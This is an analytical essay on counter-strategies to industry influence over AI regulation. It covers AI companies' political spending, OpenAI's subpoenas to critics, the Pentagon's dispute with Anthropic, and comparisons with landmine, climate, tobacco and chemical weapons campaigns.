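If it is wrong for rich companies and donors to buy influence over the people who will regulate them, it is also wrong when Anthropic's executives do it. Their doing so fits Clifford Bob's view that rival networks use the same tactics. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it asks for. In the statement announcing its July gift, it calls for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company also set up an ordinary corporate PAC in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), though its employees can each give it no more than \$5,000 a year.

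Leading the Future's super PACs are arguably more open about their donors than Public First's. Four named people gave about 93 per cent of the money Leading the Future's super PACs raised, whereas much of Public First's election money came through a non-profit that keeps most of its donors secret. However, Leading the Future moved more than \$30 million in spending through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to The Intercept's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

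The case for rival funding is that fewer legislators will sponsor AI rules if they can expect an \$8 million attack and no help. That is a fair reason to defend candidates under attack, but a much weaker one to support candidates in safe seats, where the money mostly buys gratitude. Rival funding also made a dispute about public safety look like a feud between two companies, which helped Lasher reject both.

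Advocates could reduce the problem by relying on more donors and naming all of them. A small group can match a large one in a single race, though it can't do so across fifty races. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers, had nearly \$400,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future had about \$31 million. Guardrails Alliance later spent \$612,000 opposing Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, more than Leading the Future had spent helping her in the primary.

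Publicity about donors costs much less. According to Common Dreams, the campaign group Demand Progress runs a website, AI Money Watch, that lists the candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) follows 17 such committees. Publicizing donors helped defeat Philip Morris's ballot measure in California. Andrews's nickname for her opponent suggests that it can work for AI too, but nobody has measured its effect on votes, and trackers can report only what the law requires groups to disclose.

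### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. Its lawyers issued them as part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, over the company's plan to change from a non-profit structure to a more commercial one. That August, a sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode. Calvin said it asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode had co-sponsored and that was then in its last weeks before the legislature.

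Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. That is a reasonable question for a company being sued by a competitor, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state AI bill, and some of the other subpoenaed groups had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

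Encode refused to hand over the documents and said that Musk did not fund it. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not ask a judge to force Encode to comply. Newsom signed SB 53 a few weeks later. Encode and another recipient, the Midas Project, both went on criticising AI companies.

A group with a handful of employees still has to find a lawyer to answer these demands, even if it expects to win. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. A judge can cancel or narrow an excessive subpoena, but somebody has to pay for the legal work, so a shared legal fund would probably protect small critics better than another statement of their rights.

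Companies can also put legal pressure on insiders. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting, had refused. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and within days it began releasing former employees from the promise. Publicity worked quickly because OpenAI had to keep recruiting from the same small group of researchers. SB 53 now forbids large developers from using contracts to stop staff from reporting catastrophic risks, but it protects only certain safety employees.

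### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can punish a supplier in ways that no company can. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to \$200 million, and early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but officials refused. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage American systems, and it restricts how other defence contractors, as well as the Pentagon, can use Claude.

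The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that the company that made it will not alter or withdraw it during an operation because the company disapproves of the mission. Congress can ban a use of AI, and the ban would apply to every supplier.

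This justifies buying from another supplier, but the designation went much further. Any developer can alter its own model through an update, so the risk was hardly unique to Anthropic. Officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude on their terms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the product was dangerous. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract ruled out the same two uses, although the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law to set the limits. Other suppliers could conclude that they may hold Anthropic's view as long as they do not insist on enforcing it.

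Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two laws. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August the court found that the designation had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

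Suing was probably worthwhile, because it forced officials to defend their reasons before judges and removed one of the two designations. But Anthropic could afford to fight both while selling to millions of other customers. A small defence supplier with the same objections would see that even a company with those advantages was still under one designation after eight months in court.

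## Which counter-strategies have the best record, and how far does it carry over to AI?

Anthropic's mixed result in court does not show whether suing generally works, and the same is true of most of the victories advocates cite for their strategies. A few researchers have compared several campaigns or pooled many studies of protest, and their findings are a better basis for choosing a strategy, though they offer fewer firm conclusions than campaigners' own histories do.

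### What transferred from the earlier weapons bans

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) asked whether the campaign against autonomous weapons was likely to win a treaty. They compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, and took some evidence from the one against cluster munitions. For each campaign, they looked at how its members described the problem, whom they recruited and which institution they asked to act.

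The recruitment methods transferred well. By May 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and veterans of the mine and cluster munition bans were lobbying for it. It also had the support of Human Rights Watch. Rosert and Sauer count Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross as "gatekeepers", because a weapon rarely becomes the subject of a treaty unless one of them takes up the issue.

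Earlier campaigns' way of describing the problem worked badly for autonomous weapons. Everyone understands what it means to lose a leg or go blind, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The campaigners also borrowed the mine ban's argument that the weapon cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, but better software could one day make that false. Rosert and Sauer preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, which holds however accurate the machine becomes. They also advised campaigners to ask for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a type of weapon.

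Rosert and Sauer advised against copying the move out of the CCW, at least for now, because only 30 of its members then supported a ban and no influential government was leading them. They suggested challenging the consensus rule from inside, since consensus is a tradition that the convention doesn't strictly require. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer called a binding duty of human control difficult but feasible to get through the CCW.

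### How the prediction looks after November 2026

Rosert and Sauer expected the campaign to fail in the CCW if it kept to its strategy, and so far it has failed there, even though much of what they found missing has since appeared. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The increase from 30 is smaller than it looks, because a binding instrument is a broader demand than a ban. Still, governments from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific jointly sponsored the November proposal, the kind of coalition that Western and global South states had not managed to form in 2020.

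The campaign had also changed its message and now asks for rules on human control and a ban on systems that target people, much as Rosert and Sauer recommended. Russia and the United States still weakened the text, despite the better demand and a much larger coalition, which suggests that the decision rule mattered more than the framing.

Nobody has yet tried to get around that rule from within the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the others whether to hold a negotiating conference. If a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agrees, the conference goes ahead and every country may attend. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, so a proposal would fail if two of them backed out and nobody else joined. The margin may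 be wider, because halfway through the November conference the campaign announced that 98 states supported a binding instrument, although some of these may not be parties.

However, Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could lose the vote on holding a conference and then claim a veto over whatever the conference produced.

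World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* pointed out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, whereas the killer robots campaign had stayed for two. A third followed in November 2026. Staying was defensible in 2020, when a breakaway treaty would have attracted few members. That reason has largely gone now that a treaty has 130 supporters. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about the subject would have to pursue it elsewhere.

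### Can a treaty change countries that reject it?

Leaving a forum is worthwhile only if the resulting treaty affects somebody who would not have behaved well anyway. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), Adam Bower examined treaties that governments made without the United States, China, India or Russia. He treats international law as a social practice. Once most countries follow a rule, they begin to judge everyone by it, and a government outside the treaty ends up explaining why it departs from normal conduct. Bower found this pressure on countries outside the mine treaty. The alternative is to make concessions to every major power from the start and accept a weaker agreement. E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book notes a growing view that strong rules may be worth having even if some countries don't join.

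Bower's dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*, compares the mine treaty with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The court is closer to AI because it threatens something a great power cares about, which is control over the prosecution of its own soldiers and officials. In the 2000s, the United States got about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. It softened its opposition in 2005, when it let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, but in 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. American policy changed with each administration, and the treaty influenced it only weakly.

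Bower's evidence on mines also predates the recent withdrawals from the mine treaty. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2026) reports that all the governments that left or suspended the treaty cited national security. A treaty restricting the leading AI models would probably meet the same objection.

### What protest has changed in climate policy

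The largest comparison comes from climate policy. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch et al., 2025) reviewed 50 studies and graded the evidence for each kind of effect. It found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in its favour, and moderate evidence that it changes votes, what politicians talk about and the finances of polluting companies. There is only suggestive evidence that it affects policy and emissions, which activists ultimately want to change.

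Even the well-supported effects are modest. Commons Library's summary of the review reports that concern about climate change in Germany rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests, and that the Greens gained 2 to 2.5 points in areas exposed to the school strikes. After the group Insulate Britain blocked motorways in 2021, researchers put the chance that it had brought a government insulation scheme forward by about a year at 10 per cent. That is an expected gain of

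0.10 × 52 weeks ≈ 5 weeks

which may still be good value for a small group if the scheme was large. Another figure is harder to use. About a quarter of the projects that environmental protesters targeted were delayed or cancelled, but some of them would have run into trouble without any protest.

The review found little sign that disruptive protest turns people against the cause. Awareness of Just Stop Oil, a radical group, even seems to have raised support for moderate groups. If that holds for AI, campaigners who want development to stop may make those who want audits look more reasonable. Nearly all the studies come from Western democracies, though, so they offer little guidance on China.

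Protest raised concern most where concern had been low, which is less encouraging for AI safety advocates because many people already want more regulation of AI. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said stronger rules would make them more comfortable with the technology. Protesters may therefore achieve more by making voters and legislators treat AI as urgent than by persuading them that it is risky.

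Birhane and colleagues also cite the campaign for a waiver of patent rules on COVID-19 products, which helped change the US position in May 2021. The World Trade Organization's decision a year later covered only vaccines and gave campaigners far less than they had asked for, so a study that ended in May 2021 would have overstated the campaign's success.

### Why successes are a poor guide

Researchers usually study campaigns that won or at least became famous. Rosert and Sauer chose two successes as their comparison cases, which is a sensible way to find what winners had in common but cannot show how often the same methods fail. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Charli Carpenter explains that she instead asked why some issues attract a global campaign and others do not.

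The campaign against depleted uranium weapons never got far. Armies use this dense by-product of the nuclear industry in shells that pierce armour. In 2003 activists formed an international coalition against it and followed much of the landmine campaign's method, publicising illness among civilians in Iraq, seeking national bans and taking the matter to the UN General Assembly. Belgium, the first country to ban landmines and then cluster munitions, also became the first to ban uranium weapons, in 2007. In 2012 the Assembly passed a resolution on them by 155 votes to 4, almost the same result as its first vote on autonomous weapons. No treaty followed, and in 2023 Britain and the United States agreed to supply such shells to Ukraine.

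Someone who counts only mines and cluster munitions will conclude that the method won a treaty two times out of two. With uranium weapons it is two out of three. Raw percentages mean little with so few cases, so a common correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

- Without uranium weapons: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75 per cent
- With uranium weapons: (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60 per cent

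Nobody knows how many other campaigns failed in the same way without anyone writing about them, but three such campaigns would lower the estimate to 3/8, or about 38 per cent.

The uranium campaign isn't a clean test either, because neither of the two gatekeepers made it a priority and scientists disagreed about how much harm the shells did to civilians. AI safety advocates already have plenty of prominent supporters, so scientific disagreement about harm should worry them more than winning over gatekeepers.

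It is also hard to separate the effects of different methods. The landmine campaigners published data from field hospitals, shamed governments, recruited Princess Diana and changed the voting rule, all within a few years. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge they cannot say which component mattered most. The laser ban succeeded without a mass movement. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and worked mostly by persuading officials. So public mobilisation is not always necessary, at least when armies can easily do without the weapon.

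Military powers have also learned from seeing others write the mine and cluster munition treaties without them, and they now resist earlier in the process. Russia fought over the agenda in November, and opposition from some states prevented a second round of General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Harvard clinic. The fourteen campaigners the clinic interviewed also described tighter visa rules and a loss of funding. The clinic suggests adding national security arguments to the humanitarian ones. This is sensible when governments are rearming, but the advice comes from campaigners' judgement and nobody has tested it.

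Luck also accounts for part of the record. Substitutes that producers could sell helped the ozone treaty, and a catastrophe helped drug regulation in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to make companies prove that their medicines worked was in trouble in 1962 when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed the bill within months. Kefauver's main advantage was having a bill ready, since its requirement to prove effectiveness was largely unrelated to the safety problem that thalidomide had exposed.

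### The strategies compared

The grades below use the climate review's three terms. "Strong" would require several careful comparisons that agree, "moderate" means repeated success or one well-measured case, and "suggestive" means an isolated or disputed case.

| Counter-strategy | Tactic it answers | Strongest precedent | Condition it needed | AI instance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put victims at the centre | Reframing | Mine ban, 1997 | Visible injuries, and a weapon most armies could spare | California's companion chatbot law | Moderate |
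| Hold resisters to their own words | Professed support | Britain's reversal on cluster munitions, 2008 | A claim that outsiders could check | Google's late model card | Suggestive |
| Force out internal files | Manufactured doubt | Tobacco documents, 1998 | Courts, and records to find | SB 53's duty to keep unredacted frameworks | Moderate |
| Start small and tighten on a schedule | Delay | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Worsening evidence and saleable substitutes | EU duties for general-purpose models, without the schedule | Moderate |
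| Leave the consensus forum | Veto | Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Many states ready to sign without the major powers | General Assembly votes, but no separate talks yet | Moderate for getting a treaty, suggestive for changing non-members |
| Write promises into law | Policy substitution | European limits on car emissions, 2009 | A numerical target and yearly checks | State laws on safety frameworks | Suggestive |
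| Defend local lawmaking | Preemption | Repeal of state limits on local smoking rules | Campaigners who would not trade local power away | The Senate's 99 to 1 vote, 2025 | Moderate |
| Name the funders | Campaign money | Philip Morris's defeat in California, 1994 | Donors whom the law makes public | AI Money Watch | Suggestive |

No strategy's record is rated "strong". Scheduled tightening has the best outcome, because countries almost entirely stopped making the chemicals it covered. The effect of releasing the tobacco files was measured best, because researchers could compare places that saw more of the advertising based on the files with places that saw less. Holding resisters to their words has only one clear success, which is limited evidence, but it takes little effort and is worth doing anyway.

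Birhane and colleagues are gloomier and think that efforts against the tobacco, drug and oil industries often failed to meaningfully counter corporate power. That is fair if the aim was to make those industries less powerful, but too harsh if the aim was to win particular rules, since smoking bans and drug trials are now routine in much of the world.

### Where AI resembles the precedents

Few companies can train the most advanced models, and this mostly helps advocates. Regulators have a short list of firms to watch, as they did with CFCs. But the governments that host those firms gain something close to a veto, as the nuclear powers have over disarmament. By contrast, small companies and even armed groups can assemble simple autonomous weapons, such as drones, from commercial parts, so a rule that works for data centres may be useless for these weapons.

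AI's high military and economic value is the resisters' greatest advantage. Nuclear weapons are also highly valued, and the treaty banning them has not removed any. But high value protects a product much better from a ban than from required testing. Medicines and airliners are worth enormous sums, yet governments require extensive testing of both before sale. The precedents are therefore discouraging for a ban on powerful AI but fairly good for an approval process.

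The speed of AI development also favours resisters, since a rule that names a particular technology can be out of date before it applies. The nearest precedent is European carmakers, who adapted their cars to a fixed laboratory test faster than officials revised it. Rosert and Sauer's advice to regulate the human role instead of the weapon helps here, because a duty to keep a person in control means much the same for next year's drone as for this year's. Lawyers would still argue over how much control is enough. Speed does help advocates in one way. Cigarette companies could deny the link to lung cancer for a long time because the disease takes decades to develop, whereas an AI model's failures can embarrass its maker within weeks.

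Because some of the harms lie in the future, advocates cannot show photographs of the victims. Campaigners against blinding lasers had the same problem. In the 1970s diplomats treated the lasers as one of several "future weapons" and worried more about napalm, which was already burning people. Even so, governments banned the lasers before armies had widely adopted them. Autonomous weapons may now be at a similar stage. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. The analogy is weaker for the loss of control over an advanced AI system, because anyone can imagine being blind by closing their eyes, but no comparable experience makes a rogue AI model feel real.

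Resisters also benefit when a rule is hard to verify, because a government can refuse it on the ground that its rivals would cheat. That fear is sometimes justified. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The 1993 convention against chemical weapons is a more hopeful precedent, because it lets international inspectors into private factories under rules that protect trade secrets. AI falls somewhere between the two. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector inside one cannot tell what a model is being trained to do without access to its code and records.

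The same chemical weapons treaty offers a precedent for AI companies, which promote some safety norms and resist others. The main association of American chemical makers helped test the treaty's inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997, partly because countries in the treaty would restrict chemical trade with those outside it. This support made it hard for opponents to call the treaty bad for business. AI companies that endorse audits can help advocates in the same way. But chemical companies earned almost nothing from nerve gas, so they could support a complete ban without losing much revenue. AI companies are more likely to support inspections that leave their main product on the market than a ban on it.
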